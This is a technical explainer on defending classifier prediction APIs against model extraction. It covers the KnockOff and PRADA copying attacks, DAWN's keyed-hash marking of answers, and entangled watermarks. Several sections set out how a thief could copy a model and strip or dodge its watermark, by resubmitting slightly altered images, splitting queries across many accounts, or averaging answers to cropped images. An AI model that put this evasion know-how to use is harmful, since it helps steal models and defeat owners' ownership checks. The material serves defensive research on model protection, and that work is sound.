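# Watermarking classifier prediction APIs against model extraction

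## What is model extraction, and what can a watermark do about it?

Model extraction means copying a machine-learning model with no access to it beyond sending it inputs and reading its answers. The models here are classifiers, which sort an input (in most of this research, an image) into one of a fixed list of classes, such as 200 species of bird or 43 kinds of traffic sign. A company with a good classifier often keeps it on its own servers and sells access through a prediction API, which accepts inputs over the internet and returns the classifier's answers. Customers never see the model's internal parameters, but each answer shows something about how the model behaves, and a customer who collects enough answers can train a second model to behave in much the same way.

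The protected model is the owner's classifier, and the copy is the model that a customer trains on the classifier's answers. A watermark is a hidden quirk in the copy's behaviour that lets the owner recognise the copy later, much as a mapmaker might draw a nonexistent street and then look for it on rival maps.

### From answers to a copy

A classifier with *m* classes is a function *F* that turns an input *x* into *m* probabilities that add up to one. Its predicted class is the one with the highest probability. An API can return only that class, called a hard label ("cat"), or the whole list of probabilities, called a probability answer (cat 0.81, dog 0.12, fox 0.04 and so on). A probability answer is more useful to a thief because it shows how close the other classes came.

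Most extraction attacks fit a general procedure that Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, set out:

1. The attacker gathers some unlabelled inputs.
2. The attacker sends them to the API and records each answer as though it were the correct label.
3. The attacker picks a network design and training settings, and trains a copy on the resulting pairs.
4. With the help of the copy, the attacker makes new inputs, sends those to the API as well, and trains again on the enlarged collection. This step repeats until the budget for queries runs out.

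Much of the attacker's saving comes from not having to label any images by hand. The obvious motive is to take the owner's business. Juuti and colleagues add that an attacker may also want the copy for finding adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier err, and then use these against the protected model.

### Two standard attacks

Experiments on watermarks rely heavily on two attacks, which differ mainly in where the inputs come from.

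KnockOff uses natural images that can be unrelated to the protected model's task. *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) assumes an attacker who doesn't know the training data, the network design or even what the classes mean. The attacker takes pictures from a large public collection such as ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and records the probabilities the API returns for all classes on each picture. The copy starts as a network that already recognises ImageNet categories. The attacker then trains it to minimise the cross-entropy −Σ *p*ₖ log *q*ₖ, where *p*ₖ is the protected model's probability for class *k* and *q*ₖ is the copy's, so that the copy learns to reproduce the probabilities for every class.

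With 60,000 randomly chosen queries, copies of four classifiers reached 81% to 96% of the originals' accuracy. A copy of the bird classifier built from ImageNet pictures identified 68.0% of the test birds correctly, against 76.5% for the original, even though only about 1% of the classifier's 200 species appear among ImageNet's categories. Orekondy and colleagues also tried the attack on a commercial service that reports facial characteristics, and for $30 in query fees obtained copies with 76% to 82% of its accuracy. Another version of KnockOff uses the answers it receives to adjust its choice of pictures. It needs far fewer queries when the pool contains the owner's training images, but gains less otherwise.

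Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, repeated the KnockOff attack with 100,000 ImageNet pictures against five classifiers and recovered 0.75 to 0.97 of their accuracy. The recovered share fell from 0.97 to 0.59 against a small traffic-sign network that its owner had trained from scratch. This suggests that KnockOff works partly because the owner and the thief both start from networks pretrained on ImageNet. Researchers still use KnockOff, which is one of the two extraction attacks in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026).

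The PRADA attack suits a thief with very few natural images. (The name properly belongs to a detector that Juuti and colleagues proposed alongside it.) The attacker starts with perhaps ten real samples per class and trains a first, poor copy *F*′. For each sample the attacker then picks some other class *c* at random and shifts the image slightly towards it:

*x*′ = *x* − ε · sign(∇ₓ *L*(*F*′(*x*), *c*))

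*L* is the training loss, the gradient ∇ₓ*L* shows which way to change each pixel to raise that loss, and ε limits the size of the change. The attack splits the change into several small steps. Over successive rounds, the images move closer to the copy's current class boundaries, and the API's answers show where the protected model's boundaries are. If the collection grows fourfold each round, 100 real images of handwritten digits become 102,400 queries in five rounds, nearly all synthetic.

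On digits, the finished copy agreed with the protected model on 97.9% of test images, up from 82.9% with the real samples alone. On traffic signs, agreement rose only from 32.0% to 47.6%, while a cruder method, random colour changes, reached 62.5%. Hard labels were enough for copying predictions; full probabilities mostly helped with adversarial examples. *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on defences, observes that attacks of this kind trace decision boundaries and so produce much less accurate copies than other attacks do. KnockOff is therefore the more serious commercial threat, but the PRADA attack is useful in watermark experiments because its queries don't resemble those of any ordinary customer.

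### Why owners turned to deterrence

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a fragmented field of defences that includes perturbation (altering the answers), watermarking, anomaly detection (spotting suspicious queries) and differential privacy (adding calibrated noise to limit what answers disclose). Unlike the others, watermarking leaves the thief free to make the copy. It appeals largely because the alternatives have weaknesses.

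Some defenses try to detect extraction from the queries a customer sends. Juuti and colleagues' detector measures the distances between a customer's successive queries and raises an alarm when their distribution deviates from a normal distribution. It caught every extraction attack known at the time without a false alarm, but Atli and colleagues point out that it does not work against KnockOff, whose queries are natural images. They built a filter that separates images belonging to the protected model's task from all others. On four of five tasks, it stopped 93% to 99% of KnockOff's queries and let through the same share of honest ones. On the fifth, which was to classify 256 kinds of everyday objects, it stopped 63% of KnockOff's queries and would have rejected 44% of honest ones.

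Even the good detection results depend on the thief sending images unrelated to the API's task. A thief who knows what the API is for can collect relevant unlabelled images, and Atli and colleagues concede that these queries then look like any other customer's. The thief can also defeat monitoring of individual customers by spreading queries over many accounts. Query limits slow the thief down, but they also restrict honest customers.

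Returning less detailed predictions has a similar drawback. On a 256-class model, Orekondy and colleagues found that rounding probabilities to two decimals left the copy with 0.99 of the accuracy it would otherwise have had, and that returning only the top five classes left 0.96. Returning only the predicted class, known as a hard label, left between 0.76 and 0.84. Atli and colleagues measured a larger effect in some cases. With hard labels, the accuracy of their copy of the bird classifier fell from 54.8% to 18.0%, while that of their copy of the traffic-sign classifier fell only from 92.4% to 91.6%. Withholding probabilities therefore gives protection that varies greatly from task to task, and a clinic that wants to know how confident the model is about a retinal scan always loses that information.

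Atli and colleagues concluded that a strong but realistic attacker can extract complex classifiers undetected, and recommended more work on deterrence. If an owner can prove that a rival service runs on a copy, stealing the model becomes less attractive, though still possible.

Such proof requires the owner, or a judge acting for both sides, to be able to send inputs to the suspect model and see its outputs. In *DAWN*, a scheme for watermarking API answers, Szyller, Marchal and colleagues (2019) therefore don't address thieves who keep a copy for private use. They argue that a copy offered to the public does the owner the most damage, and that watermarks on films and photographs also require access to the suspected item. The argument is fair, but a watermark can't expose a firm that copies a classifier and runs it only in-house.

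### Trigger sets and backdoors

The watermarks derive from backdoor attacks. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone trains into a network, so that the network classifies ordinary inputs correctly but gives a chosen wrong answer on certain secret ones. Large networks have spare capacity, so they can memorise these exceptions and still perform their main task almost as well.

*Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) uses a backdoor to help owners show that a model is theirs. The backdoor is defined by a set of inputs *T*, called the trigger set, and a labelling that assigns each input a class other than its true one. A network carries the backdoor if it errs on ordinary inputs with at most a small probability ε and departs from the assigned labels on *T* with probability at most ε. For the trigger set, Adi and colleagues took 100 abstract images and gave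 each a random class, such as "automobile". During training, they added two trigger images to every batch of ordinary ones. To establish ownership, the owner shows the trigger images to a suspect model and counts how many of the assigned labels it returns. Anyone could make a false claim by picking odd inputs after seeing how a model answers them, so the owner must publish a cryptographically sealed version of the trigger set beforehand.

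Molloy, Zhang and colleagues addressed the same problem that year in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking* (2018). A patent by four of them, including Gu and Huang, describes training a network to give a predefined label to any data item that contains the owner's mark, then querying a suspect online service with a marked item.

Adi and colleagues considered a company that sells the model itself. A dishonest buyer then starts with a network that already contains the backdoor, and further training often fails to remove it. In extraction, the thief instead trains another network on inputs of their own choosing. These do not include the trigger set, so the new network tends not to learn an ordinary trigger-set watermark.

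### Marking the answers or marking the model

An owner can put the watermark in the API's answers, as DAWN does. The API returns deliberately wrong answers, called marked answers, to a small share of each customer's queries. A thief who trains on them unknowingly builds the backdoor into the copy, and the queries that received marked answers become the trigger set. The owner does not need to retrain the protected model, and because different customers send different queries, a match can also point to the account behind the copy. But honest customers receive wrong answers too, which Atli and colleagues think may be unacceptable in uses such as malware detection. The owner must also build the trigger set from whatever queries the thief sends, and cannot control how the thief trains the copy.

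The alternative is to build the watermark into the protected model so that copying the model also copies the mark. For instance, the owner might train the model to represent trigger inputs and ordinary inputs with the same internal features, so that a thief who reproduces the ordinary behaviour also reproduces the hidden behaviour. The owner can then design the trigger inputs freely, and the API doesn't have to return false answers. But the method works only if the hidden behaviour survives when the thief trains the copy without any trigger inputs. If all customers query the same marked model, the owner can use a match to identify a copy but can't tell from it who made the copy.

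### Test accuracy and watermark accuracy

Every experiment on these schemes uses two measures. Test accuracy is the share of held-out ordinary inputs that a model classifies correctly. Watermark accuracy is the share of the trigger set on which it gives the owner's unusual label. Adi and colleagues' results show how to read the two together. They compare networks with and without a watermark on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are collections of small pictures in 10 and 100 classes.

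| Training data | Watermark | Test accuracy | Watermark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | no | 93.42% | 7.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | yes | 93.81% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | no | 74.01% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | yes | 73.67% | 100% |
| ImageNet | no | 66.64% | 0% |
| ImageNet | yes | 66.51% | 100% |

The networks without a watermark show the chance match rate, which is the watermark accuracy that an independently trained model reaches by accident. With random labels, this rate should be near one in ten for ten classes and one in a hundred for a hundred classes, and the measured figures are close to that. A watermark accuracy means little without this baseline. When Adi and colleagues trained their marked ImageNet network further on CIFAR-10, its watermark accuracy fell to 24%. That is still strong evidence that the model came from the marked network, because the chance match rate with 1,000 possible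 labels is about zero.

Test accuracy on the protected model, or on the API's replies after the owner has altered some of them, shows how much accuracy honest customers lose because of the watermark. The copy's test accuracy shows whether the thief has a model worth selling. It also helps determine whether a removal attack, which is any processing of a copy to erase the watermark, has worked. The attack succeeds only if it lowers watermark accuracy to about the chance match rate without a large drop in the copy's test accuracy.

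## How does DAWN watermark the answers of an API?

DAWN is a filter between the protected model and its customers that either passes on each of the model's answers or replaces it with a wrong one. The design dates from June 2019, and Szyller and colleagues published the final paper at the ACM Multimedia conference in October 2021. They present DAWN as the first watermark meant to deter model extraction.

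For each query, the filter uses a single calculation on the input to determine both whether to change the answer and what to change it to.

### The marking rule

The calculation is a keyed hash. A hash function turns an input of any size into a fixed-length string of bits, here 256. A keyed hash also depends on a secret key, which only the owner holds. The same image and key always give the same string. Nobody without the key can predict any part of it, and changing a single pixel of the image produces a completely different string.

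DAWN cuts the string into two halves of 128 bits each. It reads the first half as a whole number *h*, which can lie anywhere from 0 to 2¹²⁸ − 1, and marks the answer if

*h* < *r* · 2¹²⁸

where *r* is the marking rate that the owner has chosen (the paper writes it *r*_w). Since *h* behaves like a random draw from the whole range, a share *r* of all images falls below the limit. With *r* = 0.005, the filter marks about one answer in 200.

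The second half of the string determines the wrong answer. It is the key for shuffling the model's highest class probabilities, so the API returns the same numbers assigned to different classes.

Here is one image followed through the filter, with invented numbers. A customer sends a photograph of a 50 km/h sign to a traffic-sign classifier with 43 classes, and the marking rate is 0.5%. The number 2¹²⁸ is about 3.40 × 10³⁸, so the limit is 0.005 times that, or 1.70 × 10³⁶. The first half of the image's hash comes out as 9.2 × 10³⁵, which is below the limit, so the filter will mark this answer. It then shuffles the top three probabilities:

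| Class | Model's probability | Probability sent to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| 30 km/h | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 80 km/h | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| the other 40 classes together | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The customer receives the answer "80 km/h" with 88% confidence. If the API returns hard labels, the reply is only "80 km/h". The filter stores the photograph and the label "80 km/h" in a list of this customer's marked answers, which becomes the trigger set. If the first half of the hash had been 2 × 10³⁶, the filter would have sent the model's own answer.

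The shuffle has to move the highest probability to another class, or the answer would still be right. Because it only rearranges probabilities that the model produced, a marked answer looks as confident as an ordinary one. Restricting the shuffle to the top classes also keeps the error believable, since the model gave 80 km/h at least a small probability but gave a deer warning sign almost none.

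The model's natural mistakes also help hide the marks. The bird classifier that Orekondy and colleagues copied was wrong on 23.5% of its test images, so a marking rate of 0.5% would have added few errors to those customers already saw. A thief could find the marks by labelling the whole collection by hand, but would then not need the API.

### Why the same image must always get the same answer

If the filter drew a random number for each query instead of computing a hash, a thief could find marked images by sending every image twice. The model is deterministic, so unmarked images would get the same answer both times. An image marked the first time would get the true answer the second time with 99.5% probability. The thief could then remove from the training data any image that got two different answers.

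DAWN uses a keyed hash of the image to decide whether to mark an answer and which wrong label to return, so repeating a query gives the same answer and reveals nothing. The hash also needs a secret key, because a thief who had read the paper could run a public hash function on each image and set aside the ones DAWN would mark.

### Slightly altered images

The hash's sensitivity also creates a weakness. If a thief changes one pixel of an image, its hash changes, but the classifier will almost always give the same prediction.

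Suppose a thief has 100,000 images and the API marks 0.5% of its answers. The first round of queries returns about 500 marked answers. The thief then changes one pixel in every image and resends them all. The new hashes produce about 500 more marks, and only two or three pictures are marked both times, so the two answers disagree for roughly 1,000 pictures. By discarding those pictures and training on the other 99,000, the thief gets rid of the watermark with just one extra round of queries.

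DAWN's remedy is to hash a simplified description of the image in place of the image itself. The paper calls the step that produces this description the mapping function. It works as follows:

1. The filter runs the image through the protected model as far as one of its middle layers.
2. That layer's output is a list of numbers, known as an embedding, which records features of the image that the model uses in classifying it.
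3. The filter replaces each number with a 1 or a 0, depending on whether it is above or below a threshold.
4. The filter hashes the resulting string of ones and zeros.

A tiny change to the pixels shifts the numbers in the embedding slightly, but most stay on the same side of their thresholds. If they all do, the altered image has the same description as the original, so it gets the same hash and the same marked answer. Because the two replies agree, the thief has no reason to suspect either.

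An altered image must keep every bit of its original description, because one flipped bit changes the hash entirely. If a description had 100 bits that flipped independently, each could flip in no more than about 0.16% of cases for 85% of the altered images to keep their original description. An owner could make the description coarser, but then different photographs would begin to share one. Whenever the filter marked a shared description, every photograph with that description would get a wrong answer, and an honest customer with many similar pictures could receive a run of errors.

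Szyller and colleagues tested the mapping function on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. When they perturbed marked images slightly, more than 85% stayed marked, whereas almost none would if the function hashed the raw pixels. A thief who sends one altered version of each image could still expose up to 15% of the marks. If every altered version had an independent 15% chance of escaping the mark, sending ten versions of each image would expose about 80% of the marks. The chances are probably correlated, because some images lie far from every threshold and their descriptions hardly ever change, so the true figure would be lower. Sending ten versions also costs ten times as much in query fees as sending one.

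Digits are also an easy case because they are small grey images with little detail. Later researchers have been sceptical about harder images. *DynaMarks* (2022), which proposes a rival watermark, states that DAWN does not protect against a thief who sends several close variants of an image when only one of them gets a false label. *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) tested its own version of DAWN, including the recognition of similar images, and found that a thief could defeat it on CIFAR-10 by averaging the answers to cropped and flipped versions of each image. Cropping and flipping move far more pixels than the small perturbations in the MNIST test, though a person would still see the same object.

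None of this affected DAWN's own experiments on whether copies learn the marks. In all of them, Szyller and colleagues replaced the mapping function with the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, so the filter hashed the raw image. This did not harm the watermark, because their simulated thieves did not send altered duplicates. But it means that the paper tests whether marks stay hidden, using MNIST, separately from whether copies learn them, and no experiment covers the complete filter.

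### How a copy comes to repeat the wrong answers

A marked answer is useful to the owner only if the copy repeats it. To label the photograph of the 50 km/h sign "80 km/h", the copy has to memorise that photograph as an exception, because nothing in it supports the label and the thief's other photographs of 50 km/h signs are labelled "50 km/h".

Ordinary training pushes the copy to learn the marked answers. Training adjusts a network to reduce its total loss. With the cross-entropy loss from the previous section, and assuming hard labels for simplicity, each image adds −ln *q* to the total, where *q* is the probability that the copy gives to the recorded label. If the thief has 99,500 honest answers and 500 marked ones, the copy might, partway through training, give each honest label a probability of 0.95 and each marked label a probability of 0.01. The honest answers then contribute about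 5,100 to the total loss and the marked ones about 2,300, or 31%. Later, when the copy gives the honest labels 0.99, their contribution shrinks to about 1,000. If the copy still hasn't learned the marked answers, they now make up 70% of the loss. As the copy learns the general patterns, fitting the exceptions becomes the main way to reduce the loss further, and a network with enough spare capacity will fit them.

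Networks usually have room to memorise these wrong labels. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports that standard image networks easily fit training sets in which every label is random. A network that can memorise tens of thousands of arbitrary labels can easily memorise a few hundred. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) adds that networks tend to learn simple shared patterns first, and it describes brute-force memorisation as making no use of such patterns. The copy can therefore learn the wrong label for one photograph and still classify other 50 km/h signs correctly. Szyller and colleagues likewise describe the marks as "individual exceptions".

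*Memorization in image classification* (2026) provides more recent evidence on how local these exceptions are. It trained networks separately on the same random labels and found that they agreed on the examples they had memorised but differed substantially on images they had never seen. If the same holds for DAWN's marks, the owner can't test a suspect with pictures that only resemble the marked ones, and must keep the exact images that the customer sent. It would also explain why the marks can vanish when a thief uses fresh images to train a second copy from the first, an attack covered in a later section. The paper also found that networks needed fewer passes over each example to memorise it when the training set was larger, which is encouraging for an owner whose thief sends 100,000 queries. But the comparison is loose, because the paper's training labels were all random, whereas more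 than 99% of the labels a thief collects are unaltered.

### Capacity and regularisation

A thief chooses the copy's design and training settings, and some choices make memorisation harder. The copy may be too small to hold many exceptions. Or the thief may use regularisation, which means techniques that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. Two very common ones are dropout and weight decay. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, so the network can't rely on just a handful of them to store an odd image. Weight decay adds a penalty for large parameters, which discourages sharp changes in the network's output around a single point.

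Szyller and colleagues tested both possibilities with 250 marks, more than twice the 109 they planned to use in their extraction tests. In most runs without regularisation, watermark accuracy was close to 100%. The networks they tried could learn as many marks as an owner would want to plant.

In some runs regularised with dropout or weight decay, the networks reproduced only 20% to 35% of the 250 marks, or 50 to 88 of them. A model unrelated to the owner's would match about 25 in a task with ten classes, so the watermark was still present but was much weaker evidence.

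Regularisation that suppresses the marks helps a thief only if the copy stays accurate. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* gives some reason for concern, since it reports that well-tuned dropout can hinder a network from fitting noise without harming its performance on real data. A thief might even weaken the marks by accident, because many people use dropout and weight decay routinely. However, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* found that networks can do well on new data without such techniques, so a thief has no pressing need for them. The strength of DAWN's watermark therefore depends on training choices that the owner neither makes nor sees.

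### Tests against real extraction attacks

The main experiments ran the KnockOff and PRADA attacks, described in the previous section, against six protected models with the filter switched on. The thief in these tests trained on every answer without trying to find the marks.

Watermark accuracy on the six copies ranged from 71% to 100%. Even 71% is far higher than an unrelated model would score, and the paper puts the owner's confidence in a claim at more than 1 − 2⁻⁶⁴ (derived in a later section). The wrong answers lower accuracy for honest customers by between 0.03% and 0.5%.

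The most surprising result is that the watermark cut the copy's accuracy on handwritten test digits from 95% to 79%. A few wrong labels should not do so much damage if the network memorises them as exceptions, as the paper's other tests suggest it usually does. The attack may be part of the explanation. PRADA starts from very few real images, so a wrong label in an early round is a sizeable share of the training set. It can shift the copy's class boundaries, and the next round's images are then based on the misplaced boundaries.

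An owner might welcome the copy's low accuracy as extra protection, since a digit classifier that errs one time in five has little commercial value. But the low accuracy also makes the experiment a weaker test of the watermark, because a thief who checked the copy against a few hundred labelled digits would immediately notice the problem and probably try again with different settings before offering it to anyone.

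Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. For one 34-layer traffic-sign model, it gives a watermark accuracy of 100% in one place and 72.54% in later tables. Either figure supports the conclusion that the copy carries the watermark, because an unrelated model would match about one mark in 43, or 2.3%. But it is unclear whether the copy learned every mark or missed more than a quarter of them. In the same later tables, the percentages for the digit model match a trigger set of 13 marks, although the plan called for 109. With 13 marks, a single answer changes the watermark accuracy by nearly eight percentage points, so small differences between those percentages mean little.

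The owner only partly controls the size of the trigger set. Its expected size is the marking rate times the number of queries, and the owner has to set the rate before knowing how many queries a thief will need. At a rate of 0.11%, a thief who sends 100,000 queries receives about 110 marked answers. But Lukas and colleagues found that about 5,000 images were enough to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier successfully if the thief started from a network already trained on other images. Those queries would yield five or six marked answers at 0.11% and 25 at 0.5%. A higher rate gives the owner more evidence against thieves who send few queries, but it also means more wrong answers for honest customers.

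### Tracing a copy to an account

The marking rule does not depend on the customer, so two customers who send the same image get the same reply. The filter stores a list of marked answers for each customer, and these lists differ because customers send different images.

When a suspicious service appears, the owner can test it with each customer's list. Suppose Anna's account received 109 wrong labels and Ben's received a different 109. If the suspect returns 100 of Anna's wrong labels and 11 of Ben's, then whoever built it trained on Anna's answers. With ten classes, about 11 of Ben's labels would match by chance. DAWN has the owner register the lists with a judge in advance so that the owner can't invent them later, which the section on false accusations discusses further.

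DAWN can tell customers apart only to the extent that they send different images. Two customers who both draw on ImageNet may well send some of the same pictures. If half of Ben's images were also in Anna's collection, about half of his marks would be hers too, and a copy made from Anna's answers would match more than half of Ben's list. Anna's list would match almost completely, so the owner could still tell the two apart by testing both accounts, but an owner who tested only Ben's could wrongly conclude that he made the copy.

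### Colluding customers and fake accounts

Thieves can work together, and a single thief can open many accounts under false names. Szyller and colleagues required DAWN to resist this. The requirement matters because thieves with several accounts have two ways around the watermark.

DAWN uses one key for the whole model, so accounts that send the same image receive the same answer. If each customer had a different key, two accounts that sent the same image would almost never both receive a marked answer, and they could compare answers and find a mark wherever they disagreed. This would work like the one-pixel trick, with a second account in place of an altered image.

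The accounts could also divide the queries among themselves. DAWN would still mark answers, since its rule depends only on the image. Ten accounts that send 10,000 images each together receive about as many marked answers as one account that sends 100,000. When the thief pools the answers to train a copy, the training data includes all the marked ones.

Dividing the queries among several accounts weakens the evidence against each one. At a marking rate of 0.11%, each of the ten accounts would have about 11 marks. The copy would match most of them, so the owner could see that all ten accounts score far above chance. Their combined list would be as strong evidence as the single account's list of 110. But with 1,000 accounts of 100 images each, most would have no marks, and hardly any would have two. No single account's list could then prove anything, and the owner would need another way to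 tell which accounts belonged together, such as shared payment details or internet addresses.

The owner also could not detect a copy by testing the suspect with every mark the filter had issued. Suppose the API had answered 100 million queries and issued 110,000 marks, 110 of them to the thief's accounts. A copy with ten classes would match about 11,000 of the marks by chance, give or take 100. The thief's marks would add about 99 matches, which is no more than the ordinary variation in that count.

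## How do entangled watermarks survive when the thief never queries them?

DAWN gives customers some wrong answers. An owner who wants to avoid that can train the watermark into the protected model instead. But the answers a thief collects then contain little or no information about an ordinary trigger set, so the copy usually doesn't learn the watermark.

### Why copies lose ordinary trigger sets

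*Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2020) explains the loss with a network that has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂. It should output 1 if *x*₁ + *x*₂ is greater than 1, and 0 otherwise. Ordinary inputs lie between 0 and 1. The owner adds a secret rule that the output is also 1 whenever *x*₂ = −1, whatever *x*₁ is.

A single hidden unit that computes max(0, −*x*₂) would be enough to implement the secret rule. It outputs 1 when *x*₂ = −1, which can raise the network's answer to 1. It outputs 0 for every ordinary input, so it doesn't affect any answer the thief receives.

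A copy trained on ordinary inputs learns roughly

probability of answer 1 = sigmoid(0.96 *x*₁ + 1.08 *x*₂ − 1)

where sigmoid(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. This is a good copy of the main task, since the probability passes one half when *x*₁ + *x*₂ is about 1. But at *x*₁ = 0.5 and *x*₂ = −1 the sum in the brackets is −1.6 and the probability is 0.17, so the copy answers 0. It does so for every *x*₁ between 0 and 1, and its watermark accuracy is zero. The thief removed the watermark without knowing that it existed.

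Large networks can separate the two tasks in a similar way. Jia and colleagues recorded how often each neuron in a marked network activated on ordinary inputs and on triggers, and found that the two activated largely different neurons. Training a new network to copy the ordinary behaviour does not push it to reproduce the neurons that only triggers activate.

Yang, Dang and Chang (2019), in *Effectiveness of Distillation Attack and Countermeasure on Neural Network Watermarking*, had already reached much the same diagnosis. They trained a digit classifier to give randomly chosen labels to 1,000 computer-generated images. The watermark accuracy stayed at 100% when they deleted 40% of the network's parameters, rounded the rest or trained the network further. They then used distillation to train a smaller network on the first one's probabilities together with the true labels. The smaller network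 still classified 98% of digits correctly, but its watermark accuracy was no better than chance. In a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, the network memorised the watermark images only after it had learned most of the main task, which fits the idea that it stores the two separately.

*Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) confirms that watermarks can be lost in extraction itself. It tested both neural networks and classifiers that encode each input as a very long vector. On all four datasets, copies trained on hard labels agreed closely with the protected model on ordinary inputs but matched the triggers only at the chance rate. The same kind of watermark could survive when the thief had the marked model and continued training it, so surviving further training is not evidence that a watermark will survive extraction.

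In *T2S*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how the loss depends on the thief's queries. In one comparison, the triggers were images with an unrelated pattern stamped on them, and every protected model had a watermark accuracy of 100%. Two of the three thieves used KnockOff with images from the owner's own training set. The third used DFME, an attack that needs no real images because it trains a second network to generate the queries.

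| Protected model's task | KnockOff, probability answers | KnockOff, hard labels | DFME, invented queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.2% | 0% | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.7% | 0% | 72.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1.1% | 0% | 65.1% |

The last column supports the explanation from the two-input example. Invented queries can be unlike anything in the owner's data, so some of them probably fall in regions where the watermark affects the answers. This helps an owner little in practice, because DFME used 20 million queries, compared with KnockOff's 50,000. DFME also produced poor copies on the two harder tasks, with a test accuracy of 12% on Tiny-ImageNet.

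A watermark that isn't entangled can sometimes survive even when the thief sends only ordinary images. In tests on CIFAR-10 with hard labels, Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025) found in *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* that ordinary trigger sets kept between 0% and 19.5% watermark accuracy in copies, depending on the type of image. But one scheme that doesn't link triggers to ordinary images kept 96.5%, which surprised the researchers. The network was a vision transformer, and the triggers were photographs of house numbers that the owner had labelled "airplane". Possibly, a network with no class for house numbers may put most of them in a single class. If that class happened to be "airplane", an unmarked network would score highly too, so a figure like this should be reported with the rate at which unmarked networks match the triggers' labels by chance.

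### What a copy can inherit

A watermark can reach the copy only if it affects the protected model's answers to the inputs the thief sends. Yang and colleagues built the first remedy on this idea. They trained a separate network only on the trigger set, then trained the main classifier to match both the true labels and the separate network's outputs on ordinary images. This left traces of the watermark in the classifier's ordinary answers. After distillation, the digit classifier kept a watermark accuracy of 22% to 33% above chance, whereas almost none of the watermark had survived with the ordinary trigger set. The method lowered test accuracy by 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points.

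*Class-feature Watermark* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason why the two tasks must overlap somewhat. Its theorem concerns a linear model, which multiplies its input by a table of numbers to produce an output vector. When a thief fits a copy to such a model's answers, the copy can only output weighted sums of those answers. No weighted sum can produce a watermark output that is at right angles to every answer the thief received, so the copy can't carry that watermark.

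Real classifiers aren't linear, so Xiao and colleagues also tested the connection experimentally. At each layer of a network, they averaged the internal representations of the triggers and of ordinary inputs separately, then computed the cosine similarity of the two averages (0 means they point in unrelated directions, 1 means they point the same way). They used the lowest value across the layers as their measure of entanglement. Across seven watermark and backdoor schemes, copies of more entangled models had higher watermark accuracy. For the backdoor schemes, watermark accuracy fell sharply when entanglement was below 0.3. The type of trigger mattered much less, and even a backdoor triggered by a crude sticker on the image passed to copies if entanglement was high enough.

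A watermark can survive below this threshold, however. In the same paper, one variant of the researchers' own watermark had an entanglement of 0.04, yet copies of the watermarked model still reached a watermark accuracy of 69%. This variant differs from the backdoor schemes in the comparison because it puts images from several unrelated classes into one invented class. Entanglement still predicts survival fairly well among similar designs.

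### The soft nearest neighbour loss

Jia and colleagues' Entangled Watermark Embedding (EWE) raises entanglement during training. It uses the soft nearest neighbour loss, a formula that measures how thoroughly two groups of inputs are mixed together inside a network and that training can push up or down. *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss* (Frosst, Papernot and Hinton, 2019) developed this loss from an earlier version.

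Take a batch of *b* inputs, each with a group label *y*ᵢ, and let *x*ᵢ be the list of numbers that represents input *i* at some layer. Imagine picking a random neighbour for each point, with nearby points much likelier to be picked than distant ones. The loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the neighbour belongs to the same group:

SNNL = −(1/*b*) Σᵢ ln [ *S*ᵢ / *A*ᵢ ]

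*S*ᵢ = sum of exp(−‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ‖² / *T*) over all other points *j* in the same group as *i*

*A*ᵢ = the same sum over all other points in the batch

The loss is close to zero when the groups are far apart, because each point's neighbour almost certainly comes from its own group. It rises as the groups mix and more neighbours come from the other group, so a high loss means high entanglement.

The temperature *T* sets how much distant points count. With *T* = 1, two triggers at 0 and 1 on a line and two ordinary inputs at 3 and 4 give a loss of 0.02. If the two kinds alternate, with triggers at 0 and 2 and ordinary inputs at 1 and 3, the loss rises to 3.38. With *T* = 100, every point counts almost equally, so the two arrangements give similar losses, 1.04 and 1.11. A suitable temperature depends on the typical distances in each layer, which change as the network learns, so Frosst and colleagues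 adjust *T* by gradient descent during training. EWE does the same.

Frosst and colleagues found that deliberately mixing different classes in a classifier's hidden layers slightly improved test accuracy. Average accuracy rose from 90.25% to 91.06% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and from 89.71% to 89.90% on CIFAR-10. Only the last layers have to separate the classes. Earlier layers detect features that several classes share, and mixing may encourage the network to find more of them. Even in an ordinary network, entanglement rises in these earlier layers during most of training while it falls in the final layer.

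These results are somewhat encouraging for EWE, but its task is harder. Frosst and colleagues mixed classes that the network could still tell apart at its output. EWE has to train the network to classify inputs from one class as another when they carry a small mark, and still classify them correctly when they don't.

### How EWE trains the protected model

The owner first chooses a source class, which supplies the images for the trigger set, and a target class, which supplies their label. The source images can come from the task's own data or from another dataset. In the traffic-sign example, the source class might be 50 km/h signs and the target class 80 km/h signs. The owner then adds a trigger, a small patch such as a white square, to the source images. The model should classify a plain 50 km/h sign correctly but classify one with the square as 80 km/h.

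If the owner chooses similar classes, a network can represent them with the same features more easily, but an independently trained model is also more likely to confuse them, which raises the chance match rate. Jia and colleagues screen the triggers with an unmarked model so the owner can avoid images that would receive the target label anyway.

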